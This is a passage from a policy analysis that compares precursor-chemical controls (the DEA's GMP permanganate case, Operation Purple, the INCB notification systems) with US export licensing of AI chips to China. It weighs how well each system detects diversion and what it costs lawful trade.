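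GMP argued that it did not have to notify the DEA. The permanganate was never meant to leave the ships in California, and none of the shipping documents had indicated to GMP or Eland that it would pass through the United States. The regulation on advance notice covered goods imported "for transshipment", and a freight expert testified that it did not apply to cargo that stays on board. The judge, Gail Randall, conceded that this reading might be logically compelling but rejected it because the law on shipping illegal drugs used the same words for cargo in transit. GMP also counted as the importer because it had owned the chemical since the carrier received it in China.

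DEA Administrator Donnie Marshall agreed with Randall that GMP should have given notice. But he accepted that a missing notice was not enough to justify a suspension. The DEA still needed evidence that the permanganate might be diverted.

Colombian law required a permit to handle more than 5 kilograms or 5 litres of a controlled chemical in a month. Smaller purchases needed no permit, and GMP told staff at its retail shop to copy the customer's identity card. In January 1998, Colombian police collected about 55 invoices for these small sales from the previous three months and tried to trace the buyers.

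Some of the addresses and telephone numbers on the invoices did not exist. Other invoices, issued on the same day to different people, gave the same address and telephone number, and each was for 4.6 kilograms of permanganate. The people named on them had not bought the permanganate; their employer had used their identity cards.

A Colombian prosecutor decided that GMP had not broken the law, which did not require it to find out where its products ended up. The 55 invoices came to $635.48, only 0.08 per cent of GMP's sales in those months. A DEA investigator testified that he had no information linking anyone named on the invoices to cocaine production.

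In November 1999 Randall recommended releasing the permanganate. She thought the DEA had been right to suspend the shipments, because the notice was missing and Colombia produced 70 to 80 per cent of the world's cocaine. However, GMP was reputable, and since about July 1998 it had refused to sell even small quantities to customers without a permit. Colombia had revoked GMP's own permit that August, but was letting it sell its remaining stock under supervision.

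Marshall refused in August 2000. In his view, the hearing could only decide whether the DEA had good grounds when it issued the suspension orders in May 1998. He therefore ignored GMP's reforms and later allegations, such as sales to a customer whose permit Colombia had revoked. On the earlier evidence, he concluded that GMP's sales practices made it "difficult, if not impossible" to establish where its chemicals went.

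### What GMP's permit did not cover

The DEA never showed that any of GMP's permanganate reached a cocaine laboratory, so the case is weak evidence of how much was diverted. It is better evidence of how diversion could happen without the importer breaking the law. Colombia had checked GMP, but GMP could sell to people nobody had checked. Copying the identity cards these buyers showed did not help, because the cards belonged to other people.

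The 4.6-kilogram sales also show a weakness of thresholds. The employer could buy 92 per cent of the limit on each card and get as much permanganate as it wanted by borrowing more cards. A lower threshold would have made this more tedious without preventing it. GMP's later policy of requiring a permit for any quantity would have covered these sales, but it would also have burdened every small customer with an honest use.

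American controls on cold medicines that contain methamphetamine precursors have the same weakness. Giommoni records that in 2001 the US government cut the limit on a single purchase of pseudoephedrine from 24 grams to 9. In 2006 it set a daily limit of 3.6 grams and began to require photo identification and a logbook. A pharmacy can use its logbook to spot a customer who returns, but not one who goes to ten different pharmacies, unless the pharmacies share their records.

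GMP's large sales may have been a bigger problem than its small ones. In June 1997 Colombian police found that the company had failed to record required details of nine sales made within four days. They totalled 2,450 kilograms, as much permanganate as about 530 sales of 4.6 kilograms. Marshall did not list these gaps among his reasons, and the buyers may all have held permits. But a licensing agency that concentrates on small anonymous customers can easily miss a large diversion by a licensed customer.

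### Licences for AI chips

Whether a company needs a US licence to buy AI chips depends on its location and its owners. Buyers in countries such as Germany and Japan generally do not need one. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS requires a licence and normally refuses it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that since November 2023 this requirement has also applied to those countries' companies when they operate abroad, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs a licence too.

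The main exception for China dates from January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case decisions on chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The chips must be for users in China or Macau, and they must leave from the United States. The exporter has to provide a good deal of evidence:

- Sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
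- The total performance of the chips it sends to China and Macau will be at most 50 per cent of what it has shipped of the same product for use in the United States.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely.
- The buyer has adequate physical security and checks its own customers.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves.

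The exporter must also list any remote customers from China, Russia and six other places who will rent the chips. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must verify that the company will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. No chemical licence described here requires this much of a seller. An equivalent rule would make Eland answer for what GMP's customers did with the water they had treated.

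The first two items protect American supply and have little to do with diversion. The 50 per cent limit looks like the monthly import quotas that Colombia set for permit holders such as GMP, but BIS calculates it from American sales rather than from what Chinese buyers need, so it cannot help officials notice a company ordering more chips than its business could use. In the chemical trade, excessive orders of this kind are one of the most useful warning signs.

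BIS does not normally publish its decisions on individual licences. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to release the records on AI chips for China. They show that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000.

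These figures count approvals, not deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped". The figures cover December 2025 to May 2026, so they provide little evidence of how BIS has used the policy since then.

A licence reflects one agency's judgement of a buyer at the time of issue, and other agencies may disagree. Tencent and Alibaba appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. BIS requires exporters to confirm that a buyer is not a military end user, but it uses its own definition of the term. In 1998, several Colombian government bodies similarly vouched for GMP while the DEA considered it a risk.

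In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. Honest buyers in those countries now face the same requirement as suspicious ones, much as they did when the DEA withdrew regular-customer status from all of Colombia. BIS made an exception for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the exporter reports the sales.

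The same rule's limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies worldwide. Centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, and BIS will decide their applications case by case.

Other parts of the system still have an ownership gap. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries with different names. It suspended the change that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For AI chips, the rule on Chinese parent companies covers much of the gap, but only if the exporter can find out who the parent is.

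### Approving a buyer once

Licensing every sale is slow for a data centre that orders chips year after year. BIS can instead check a foreign company in advance and approve it as a validated end user, which can then receive certain goods without individual licences. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended this to data centres in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure. Validated end users must also accept visits by American officials.

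This is close to the DEA's regular-customer status, but the initial vetting is much stricter. The extra scrutiny makes sense because a data centre may take tens of thousands of chips under one approval. A mistake in the original assessment also affects every later shipment until somebody discovers it and BIS withdraws the status.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued in January 2025 under the outgoing Biden administration. It listed model weights but dealt mainly with chips. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with broad exceptions for the United States' closest allies. Most other countries would each have had a quota equal to about 50,000 H200s for 2025 to 2027, which approved data-centre operators could have exceeded. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim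 Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the framework split the validated end-user programme into two kinds of approval. One would have let a company from the United States or a close ally build data centres in many countries, and the other would have covered a single country.

The framework also had a threshold similar to Colombia's 5-kilogram one. A company in most countries could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H200s, without a licence and without the purchase counting against the national quota. That would have spared universities and small firms a lot of paperwork. But a buyer who wanted 5,000 chips could have tried to divide the order among three companies, as the employer in Medellín divided his among his workers.

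US allies and American technology companies objected strongly, arguing that the framework could weaken competitiveness and hold back AI innovation, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a legal alert by the law firm Wiley. The Trump administration gave in to them in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, but left the rule formally in force for another 18 months. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) called this "regulatory purgatory", because a later government could have begun enforcing the rule.

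The November limit on data centres still uses a volume threshold, equal to about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster notes that sites count together if they share work over a network, so operators with several sites need to consider whether BIS would add them up. An operator could still keep its sites separate and offer Chinese customers 750 H200s at each. Small bags of permanganate are as useful as one big drum once combined, but separate data centres cannot easily train one large model. They can run finished models well, so splitting the capacity would do little to hinder customers who use it for that purpose.

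### Evidence, time and staff

The three licensing systems put the work in different places:

| | Permanganate, US | Permanganate, exported from the EU | H200s, US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | 15 days' notice | Authorisation, normally within 15 working days | Licence, in principle within 90 days |
| If officials do nothing | Goods may leave | Goods stay | Goods stay |
| Who has to make the case | DEA, to stop the shipment | Exporter applies; officials need grounds to refuse | Exporter |
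| Evidence about the buyer | Name and address | Name and address of the final recipient, and any import permit | Security, customer checks, remote customers |

A 1995 presidential order set a 90-day limit for deciding an application or sending it up to the president. BIS has often been faster. In the 2023 fiscal year, with a staff of only a few hundred, it handled about 38,000 applications for all kinds of dual-use goods in an average of 38 days and refused about 2 per cent. These averages are a poor guide to applications for AI chips for China, which are politically sensitive and involve several departments.

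Chip applications are few enough for BIS to examine each one closely. BIS expected its January rule to bring in about 100 more a year. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that the 879,868 approved chips came from just 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each. By comparison, GMP alone issued about 4,490 invoices for all its products in three months, and roughly a thousand companies hold DEA registrations for List I chemicals. No agency could investigate every chemical sale as closely as BIS can investigate a chip order from Tencent.

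However, much of the evidence in a chip application comes from the buyer, through an exporter who wants to make the sale. BIS has said it will routinely check parts of what exporters certify. The laboratory test is independent, but it only establishes what the chips can do, not who will use them. A similar test would not have helped in GMP's case, where nobody doubted that the drums contained permanganate.

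### The cost to lawful trade

Most buyers of chemicals and chips are honest, and licensing makes all of them wait and fill in forms. When Marshall made his decision, officials had held GMP's first shipment for more than two and a half years, and no court had convicted the company of anything. Its lawyers pointed out that an innocent shipper could face the same thing because a shipping line changed its route.

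Official estimates tend to understate the burden. BIS calculated that 100 extra applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes each. That may be enough time to complete the form, but it cannot include collecting sales figures, questioning a Chinese cloud company about its customers or hiring a laboratory. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warned exporters about compliance burdens and the legal risk of certifying this information, even though the rule made sales easier.

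Supporters of licensing can reply that the chemical trade has operated under it for decades, even for a chemical as common as permanganate. The United States also eases the rules for low-risk buyers through waivers for regular customers, and the EU does so through yearly declarations. BIS's validated end-user programme and its exemption for American companies apply the same idea to chips.

This is a good answer to the complaint that licensing is unworkable, but it does not settle whether chip licensing is too burdensome. The chemical rules are mostly meant to let every lawful order through, so delays are a side effect that officials try to reduce. Mexico went further in 2005, when it began limiting pseudoephedrine imports to the country's legitimate needs, and in 2008 it banned almost all uses. US chip rules for China resemble Mexico's rules more than the DEA's because they are meant to limit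 lawful sales as well as prevent diversion, so faster paperwork would not satisfy a company that objects to the limit itself.

Delay is also more expensive for chips. Permanganate keeps for years in a sealed drum, so GMP could probably have sold its cargo in 2000 for much the same uses as in 1997. Nvidia now releases new data-centre chips about once a year, and a shipment held as long as GMP's would be at least a generation out of date when the buyer received it.

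## How Operation Purple tracked shipments of potassium permanganate

Colombia had licensed GMP, but the licence did not show where the company's permanganate went next. In April 1999 a group of governments began Operation Purple, in which they tracked every large international shipment of potassium permanganate from the country that made it to the firm that would use it, and told each other what they found.

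### From proposal to operation in four months

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) had introduced similar tracking in 1994 for ephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor. In December 1998, at a meeting in Wiesbaden with officials from Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, the German authorities proposed tracking potassium permanganate the same way. According to the INCB, the Germans wanted to follow every transaction from the manufacturing country to the final destination.

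Potassium permanganate was a more ambitious target because so many lawful industries buy it. Governments had also caught few suspicious orders by then. From 1996 to 1998, they stopped six major shipments totaling 227 tonnes.

In February 1999 the United States organised a second meeting, in Madrid, for the main countries that made, exported or transshipped permanganate and the countries that produced most of the cocaine. Smaller working groups settled the technical details, and tracking began on 15 April. Listing norephedrine took 39 months, but setting up Purple took only about four because nobody had to amend a treaty. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Control of precursor chemicals* (2000), a draft resolution from Colombia, the United States and four other countries, praised the operation and stressed that participation was "completely voluntary".

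Eighteen authorities took part in 1999, counting Hong Kong separately from China. They included large exporters such as China and India, and also Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, where traffickers make cocaine. Bulgaria, Mexico and Slovenia had joined by late 2000.

### What the participants agreed to do

The operation covered every shipment of more than 100 kilograms. This threshold exempted very little of the trade by weight, since the average shipment that governments monitored in 1999 was about 28 tonnes. It was also stricter than American law, which exempts imports and exports below 500 kilograms.

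Participants had to track each shipment from the manufacturing country, through every transshipment point, to the end user. They also had to examine every company involved in the deal, including brokers who never handled the goods, and warn the other countries concerned about anything suspicious. Regulators and police worked on the same cases, which the INCB considered the operation's main achievement. Regulators know who holds a permit and can alert police to unusual orders they might otherwise miss. Police can then search warehouses, which regulators usually cannot do.

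During the first phase, Germany and the United States acted as focal points, passing information between participants and sending out alerts. The INCB received copies of all correspondence and kept a database of every transaction, so it could recognise a company that had already attracted attention in another country. It also checked shipments to countries outside the operation, since those countries had not promised to do so.

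In January 2000, the participants extended the operation for an unspecified period, and the INCB took over as focal point. The INCB also began to help with shipments that brokers in third countries had arranged and whose real destination was not immediately clear.

### An 80-tonne order from Venezuela

In 1999 a company in Venezuela ordered 80 tonnes of permanganate from China. Under the operation's rules, an order like this went through several checks:

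1. The order was well over 100 kilograms, so the Chinese authorities had to examine it, along with every company involved in the sale.
2. They sent the details to Venezuela and to any country where the cargo would change ships. The focal points and the INCB also received them.
3. The INCB entered the transaction in its database and could compare it with what it knew about the companies and the usual pattern of trade.
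4. The Venezuelan authorities checked the importer. In this case they found that it did not have the proper authorisation.
5. China stopped the shipment.
6. The authorities warned the other countries concerned, which made it harder for the buyer to place the same order elsewhere.
7. Investigators then had to establish whether the order was an attempt at diversion and, if so, who was behind it.

If the importer's papers had been in order, Venezuela would have told China that it had no objection. The authorities along the route would then have followed the cargo to the end user.

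The weak point was the fourth step, because a government could give a genuine permit to a front company, and the operation's rules could not compensate for that mistake. Venezuelan importers legally brought in three other shipments that both China and Venezuela had authorised. Venezuelan investigators later determined that traffickers had set up the importers to divert the chemical, and seized these shipments and a fourth that smugglers had tried to bring in from Belgium, 73.5 tonnes in all.

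### The Hong Kong orders

Six proposed exports from China, totalling more than 1,000 tonnes, accounted for most of the permanganate that governments stopped in 1999. According to the documents for these exports, intermediaries in Hong Kong had placed the orders. The Hong Kong authorities investigated and found that the intermediaries had not placed them, and China stopped all six exports.

The orders averaged at least 167 tonnes each. GMP, Colombia's largest importer, had bought only a little more than that from its Hong Kong supplier over three years.

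An exporting country that consulted only the importing country might have missed this deception. The importing authority can check the buyer named in the papers, but it cannot easily ask a broker in Hong Kong whether the order is real. Operation Purple required checks on everyone in the chain, so the authorities who could verify the order were asked about it.

It is less clear what the orders were for. Lee, in *Global operation stings cocaine manufacturers*, reported from a Hong Kong conference that participants in the operation had stopped or seized almost 1,700 tonnes of permanganate in six months. Investigators there estimated that this could have prevented the production of 17,000 tonnes of cocaine, but the world was producing less than 1,000 tonnes a year at the time.

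By the same ratio, the six Hong Kong orders would have supplied every cocaine laboratory in the world for more than ten years. Traffickers may have wanted a large stockpile, or placed many orders because they expected most to fail. Some of the orders may have had nothing to do with cocaine, since a trader can have commercial reasons for ordering under another firm's name. The total amount of permanganate that governments stopped is therefore not a reliable measure of how much cocaine production they prevented.

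### How much they stopped

The International Narcotics Control Board published these results for the two phases, from which the percentages follow:

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 15 April to 31 December 1999 | 1 January to 1 November 2000 |
| Shipments monitored | 284 | 467 |
| Weight monitored | 8,092 tonnes | 11,162 tonnes |
| Shipments stopped or suspended | 13 | 13 |
| Weight stopped or suspended | 1,190 tonnes | 665 tonnes |
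| Share stopped, by weight | 15% | 6% |
| Share stopped, by number | 5% | 3% |

The fall from 15 to 6 per cent depends entirely on the Hong Kong orders, so it does not show that traffickers were giving up. Without those orders, the rate would have been below 3 per cent by weight in the first phase and would have risen in the second.

The INCB's report for 2000 gives the number of shipments governments monitored in the first phase as 205 in the text and 284 in a chart. The text also gives the increase to 467 as 64 per cent, which is correct for 284, but from 205 the increase would be 128 per cent. The lower figure may be an early count that nobody updated, because a year earlier the INCB had reported "over 200" transactions up to 1 November 1999.

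The UN draft resolution of March 2000 gives different figures, with 252 shipments monitored and 27 stopped or seized. It dates the operation from 1 April instead of 15 April, and the INCB's count of 13 excludes seizures. Lee's 1.7 million kilograms also includes seizures, but they do not explain why it is some 500 tonnes higher than the INCB's total, because governments in the Americas seized only about 150 tonnes in the first eight months of 1999.

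The operation gave governments a better view of the trade. In the three and a half months before it began, the INCB knew of 48 shipments totalling 1,700 tonnes, or about 490 tonnes a month. The known volume rose to about 950 tonnes a month in the first phase and 1,100 in the second. World trade in permanganate is unlikely to have doubled in a few weeks, so governments were probably reporting shipments they had previously missed or kept to themselves.

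Countries also became more willing to report their annual trade. Sixty told the INCB how much permanganate they had imported in 1999, up from 42 for 1998. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 11 of the 33 countries did so, up from four. China, India, Ukraine and Britain reported their total exports for the first time. This information helped governments recognise that some countries had been importing more than their lawful users needed.

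### Were the stopped shipments going to traffickers?

The INCB called the operation a success and recommended that it continue. Yet it had found no evidence that any of the 13 shipments suspended in 2000 was an attempt at diversion. Governments had released two of them, totalling 55 tonnes, after the companies completed the right paperwork. The INCB was still asking the governments concerned whether the 13 shipments stopped in 1999 were connected with diversion.

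This does not prove that the orders were innocent, because a buyer using a false name can disappear when the exporter refuses to ship, leaving investigators with little evidence. But a shipment may just as easily be stopped because an honest importer forgot to renew a permit. The total weight of stopped shipments is therefore a poor measure of how much permanganate traffickers failed to get.

Seizures in Colombia are better evidence. Colombian authorities seized more than 70 tonnes of permanganate in 1999, and the International Narcotics Control Board attributed the seizure of seven consignments, totalling 48 tonnes, to Operation Purple. Smugglers had sent five of the seven from South Korea, Spain, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States, disguised with new labels on the containers or false descriptions on the customs forms, which few honest importers would do. After Colombia seized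 12 tonnes from South Korea, investigators found another 750 kilograms there, and police arrested Colombian and South Korean nationals.

Forty-eight tonnes of permanganate is only about 4 per cent of the amount that participants stopped in the first phase, but the case that it was diverted is much stronger.

Another possible objection is that a growing share of the trade went to countries outside the operation. The INCB put their share at 40 per cent of the weight monitored in the first phase and 48 per cent in the second, although its chart suggests nearly 42 per cent for the first. In 2000, participants sent 5,408 tonnes to countries that had not agreed to track it further.

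Most of this went to Asia, far from the cocaine laboratories. Asian countries outside the operation received 3,962 tonnes in the second phase, while those in the Americas received 651 tonnes, or 6 per cent of all monitored trade. The rising share is therefore weak evidence that traffickers had changed their suppliers. However, South Korea was also outside the operation, and smugglers had already used it to send permanganate to Colombia.

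### Signs that permanganate was scarce

The Colombian authorities reported in 1999 that the black-market price of permanganate had risen, as would be expected if the operation was keeping the chemical from cocaine producers. The INCB also heard that traffickers were experimenting with substitutes, although these were more expensive, less widely traded and harder for untrained chemists to use.

Chemists can look for the same effect in the cocaine. Producers use permanganate to remove certain impurities by oxidation, so a laboratory can tell from the remaining impurities how thoroughly a sample was oxidised. An American study of cocaine seized around the world found that fewer than 10 per cent of samples were highly oxidised. According to the INCB, producers were using oxidising chemicals less than at any other time.

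The scarcity seems to have lasted for a while. DEA's *Microgram Bulletin* (2003) classed about 15 per cent of cocaine samples from the last quarter of 2002 as highly oxidised and 56 per cent as minimally oxidised or not oxidised. The highly oxidised share had risen slightly from under 10 per cent, but nearly all of these samples came from seizures in the United States, so the rise may only reflect a different mix of samples.

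Producers who could not get permanganate, however, could skip the oxidation step and still sell a less refined cocaine. These tests are therefore good evidence that permanganate was scarce, but not that cocaine was. That is a question for econometric studies of cocaine supply.

Cocaine refiners now show little sign of difficulty. DEA's *CY2024 Annual Cocaine Report* (2025) gives an average purity of 84 per cent for the samples its regional laboratories tested, after increases every year since 2020. This is a rough indication at best, because purity also depends on how much dealers dilute the drug, and the laboratories measured it in only about a quarter of their samples.

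### Smuggling and illicit production

Traffickers who could not order permanganate openly could smuggle it under a false description, buy it from domestic distributors, or make it themselves.

A tracking system based on export papers cannot follow a drum of permanganate if the papers describe it as something else. Participants found such drums through inspections and police work, and some had come from participating countries. It is not certain that the operation pushed traffickers into smuggling. The INCB noted that authorities had identified cases at the beginning of 1999, before tracking began, and could not tell whether smuggling was an established method or a response to the new attention. If it was an established method, governments may have discovered it because they had started to look.

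Operation Purple also did not cover sales within a country. Colombia seized another 23 tonnes in 1999, which the INCB took as evidence of diversion from domestic distributors and smuggling across nearby borders. The operation would have missed the people in Medellín who bought 4.6 kilograms at a time, both because they bought from a local shop and because they bought far less than 100 kilograms.

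Colombian authorities also found an illicit laboratory that was making permanganate. The INCB presented this as a sign that the operation was working, because cocaine producers would have little reason to make the chemical if they could easily divert it. The inference is reasonable, but illicit production also gave them a supply that trade monitoring could not track.

By 2004, the US government thought traffickers had found a way around the tracking of legal trade as well. INCSR's *Chemical Controls* (2004), a chapter of the State Department's annual report on narcotics, concluded that traffickers were turning to countries outside the operation. These countries lacked the information that participants shared when they decided whether to allow exports, and many had no working system of controls.

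### Topaz, Prism and Cohesion

The INCB wanted to repeat Operation Purple with acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin. In October 2000, officials from 27 countries met in Antalya, Turkey, and agreed to start Operation Topaz.

Topaz copied Purple's tracking of shipments from manufacturer to final destination and added a second part, in which police would trace seized acetic anhydride back to where traffickers had obtained it. Governments needed this because they were seizing a lot of the chemical without knowing its source. In 1998 they seized more than 155 tonnes, but only Germany and Iran reported stopping any shipments. Turkey seized 29 tonnes in 1999, including 21 that smugglers had hidden in vehicles. Even a perfect record of legal exports would not have shown Turkish police where the smugglers had loaded those vehicles.

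In Colombia, thieves were stealing acetic anhydride on its way from the port to legitimate customers, so a check on the buyer would have found nothing wrong.

The INCB reported positive results from Topaz's first eight months, according to RFE/RL's *UN* (2002). Two years later, however, the State Department reported that traffickers were buying from countries that did not take part, which had also been a problem with Purple. It was particularly worried about Afghanistan's Central Asian neighbours, which had weak controls.

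Project Prism, which began in 2003, covers the chemicals and equipment for making synthetic drugs such as methamphetamine and ecstasy. These are harder to monitor than the chemicals for making cocaine and heroin. Cocaine and heroin production depends on coca and opium poppies, which grow in a few regions, and uses large quantities of chemicals close to the fields. A methamphetamine laboratory can be small and almost anywhere, and its operators can extract the chemicals they need from cold remedies. Officials therefore cannot concentrate on imports to a few countries, and a shipment too small to merit attention under Operation Purple could supply such a laboratory for a long time.

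Prism's organisers have therefore also run shorter, narrower operations. One of these, Operation Crystal Flow in 2007, focused on shipments between the Americas, Africa and West Asia. It identified 35 suspicious shipments and prevented the diversion of 53 tonnes of chemicals.

The steering committees of Operations Purple and Topaz met in Mexico in October 2005, reviewed the results and merged the two operations into Project Cohesion. The INCB (2006) explained that traffickers had changed their methods, partly because the monitoring had succeeded. In 2006 it introduced PEN Online, an electronic system through which governments could send the routine notifications.

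### Why governments could manage it

Very few countries made permanganate. When the UN asked governments about permanganate and acetic anhydride in 2000, six manufacturing countries replied about permanganate and 11 about acetic anhydride. The International Narcotics Control Board also found that, although the volumes were large, few companies traded permanganate internationally and they made few separate shipments. The 467 shipments in the second phase came to about 11 a week, shared among 21 authorities.

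All the manufacturing countries took part, so every lawful shipment began in a country that had agreed to report it. The INCB could therefore count even the exports that went to non-participants. If one large producer had stayed out, a trafficker whose order China refused could have bought from that producer instead. An illicit laboratory in Colombia that makes potassium permanganate is also a producer outside the operation, though a small one, and governments cannot bring it in by agreement.

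AI chips meet the first two conditions at least as well as permanganate does. A few companies design nearly all of the most advanced chips, and BIS's approvals for China came from a small number of large applications. Getting every producer to take part would be much harder, because China makes its own AI chips and has no obvious reason to help the United States track American chips.

Purple also relied on officials in the countries where importers and brokers were based. China stopped the 80-tonne shipment because Venezuelan officials had checked the importer, and the 1,000 tonnes because Hong Kong officials had checked the brokers. If a restricted chip order came through Singapore or Malaysia, officials there might be willing to make similar checks, but Chinese officials would have little reason to tell the United States that a Chinese buyer was not what it claimed to be.

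## Notifying the importing country and sharing incident reports

During Operation Purple, officials in about twenty countries forwarded messages to each other about a few hundred shipments a year. The permanent network that followed handles tens of thousands of shipments and covers all the listed chemicals. It runs on three online systems that the INCB maintains in Vienna, and its legal basis is one paragraph of the 1988 Convention.

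### What article 12(10)(a) requires

A government that wants to know about incoming shipments makes a request to the UN Secretary-General under article 12, paragraph 10(a). From then on, every other member state must send it a pre-export notification before a Table I chemical leaves for its territory. The duty falls on the exporting government, which gets the details from the exporting company. The notification has to give:

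- the name and address of the exporter and the importer, and of the consignee "when available"
- the name of the chemical
- the quantity
- the expected point of entry and date of dispatch
- anything else the two governments have agreed to exchange.

This minimum does not include the intended use or, when a broker is listed as the importer, the firm that will receive the goods.

By November 2024, 122 governments had made the request, according to the INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025). One of them was Somalia, which had not yet joined the treaty. Many of the governments that had not asked are in Africa and Oceania. The duty applies only to Table I chemicals, but governments can also ask for notifications about Table II chemicals, as Morocco, Somalia and Viet Nam did in 2024.

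An importing government can check the buyer, ask for more information or ask the exporting country to stop the shipment, according to Australia's Office of Drug Control. The importing government may have little time to do this, because the office's *Pre-export notification* page says companies should submit the details only five working days before the goods leave.

The importing government does not have to reply, and the article gives it no veto. The exporting authority can set a deadline for objections and release the goods if it hears nothing by then. Silence may mean that officials checked the buyer and were satisfied, or that nobody read the notification.

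Some exporting countries do not treat an importing country's silence as consent. China requires a letter of non-objection before certain chemicals can go to certain countries, and in May 2024 it added 24 chemicals that the treaty does not list. British law on hazardous chemicals also requires explicit consent in some cases. Exporters must give notice at least 35 days before the year's first shipment to each country, according to *PIC prior informed consent*, a guide from HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator. If the importing country ignores repeated requests for consent, British officials can consider a waiver. Without that option, an understaffed ministry could block lawful trade by not replying.

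### Three systems in Vienna

| | What it carries | Is it compulsory? | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEN Online | Planned exports of listed chemicals | Yes, for Table I exports to governments that have asked | National authorities responsible for trade in listed chemicals |
| PEN Online Light | Planned exports of other chemicals that drug makers use | No | National authorities responsible for trade in those chemicals |
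| PICS | Seizures, thefts, suspicious shipments, illicit laboratories | No | Regulators, customs and police |

Companies cannot log in to PEN Online, so a factory that doubts a customer has to ask its own government, which can then ask the customer's government. INCB staff review all the notifications for anomalies that neither government would notice alone. In the year to November 2024, for example, exporting governments gave notice of almost 30,000 litres of safrole, an ecstasy precursor, more than 100 times the total in previous years. Nearly all of it was in one shipment to a country that had never been a major importer, so the INCB checked with the authorities that the order was legitimate.

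Governments have sent about 500,000 notifications through PEN Online since it opened in 2006, and importing authorities have viewed 85 per cent of them, according to the International Narcotics Control Board. They have not viewed the other 75,000 or so. Officials checked the buyer in at most 85 per cent of cases, because an official can view a notification without acting on it.

In the year to 1 November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notifications. Importing governments objected to roughly 2,750 of them (8 per cent, up from 5 per cent the year before). Most objections were about paperwork, and the exporting countries later released most of the shipments when nobody found evidence of a crime. The objection rate, like the tonnage that Operation Purple stopped, is therefore a poor measure of attempted diversion.

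The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) also gives a lower figure for 2024, with nearly 28,000 shipments monitored. Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment* reports over 34,000 planned shipments for 2025. The difference probably comes from how the INCB counts rather than from rapid growth, because the 2025 figure is almost the same as the number of notifications for 2023–24.

PEN Online Light, which opened in October 2022, is much smaller. By November 2024, fifteen exporting governments had used it to send almost 1,700 notifications to 66 countries and territories, and the total had reached 2,400 notifications by July 2025. The chemicals include ordinary ones such as caustic soda and acetic acid. The INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* explains that the officials who use it need not be the same ones who use PEN Online, because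 a different agency may regulate these chemicals. Importing governments have objected to about 13 per cent of the notifications. Governments can evidently still learn about shipments they do not want through a voluntary system, but only if the exporting country chooses to take part.

Agencies use the Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS) to report incidents that have already happened. They have reported more than 4,800 since 2012, and by late 2024 the system had over 700 active users in 325 agencies. Investigators use it to spot when the same company or method appears in two apparently separate cases. They can also report sites where illicit drug makers dump chemical waste, with photographs that may link one laboratory to another.

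A sister system called IONICS covers synthetic opioids and other new drugs, many of which travel by post. According to the INCB's *Protecting society against synthetic drugs* (2026), users reported 14,204 postal incidents in 2025. An analysis of 15 parcels that American officials had intercepted led Brazil's Federal Police to a trafficking network, which they broke up in March 2026. Investigators linked the network to more than 900 shipments. No single parcel would have justified an international investigation, and the officers who found the parcels could not have known about the other shipments.

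### Three tonnes of 1-boc-4-piperidone

In March 2025, authorities used PEN Online to stop three tonnes of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor, from reaching illicit drug makers. The chemical's treaty listing had taken effect only on 3 December 2024. Before then, an exporting country could have chosen to send a notification through PEN Online Light, but it would have had no treaty duty to tell anyone about the shipment.

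The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) estimates that the shipment could have made 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl. The range is chemically reasonable. Fentanyl molecules are heavier than those of the precursor, so perfect conversion of three tonnes of precursor would give about 5.1 tonnes of fentanyl, and the estimate assumes illicit chemists would achieve 28 to 65 per cent of that. Mishra converts the weight into 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses, or two milligrams per dose.

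These figures describe what the chemical could have been used to make, not how many people the interception saved. The UN's announcement also does not name the countries or companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether an official recognised the buyer, noticed that a permit was missing or found the quantity suspicious.

The case is better evidence that listing a chemical is useful. The buyer ordered through a channel where officials could see the chemical's real name, so the buyer either did not know about the new controls or expected nobody to check.

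### Why officials trust the network

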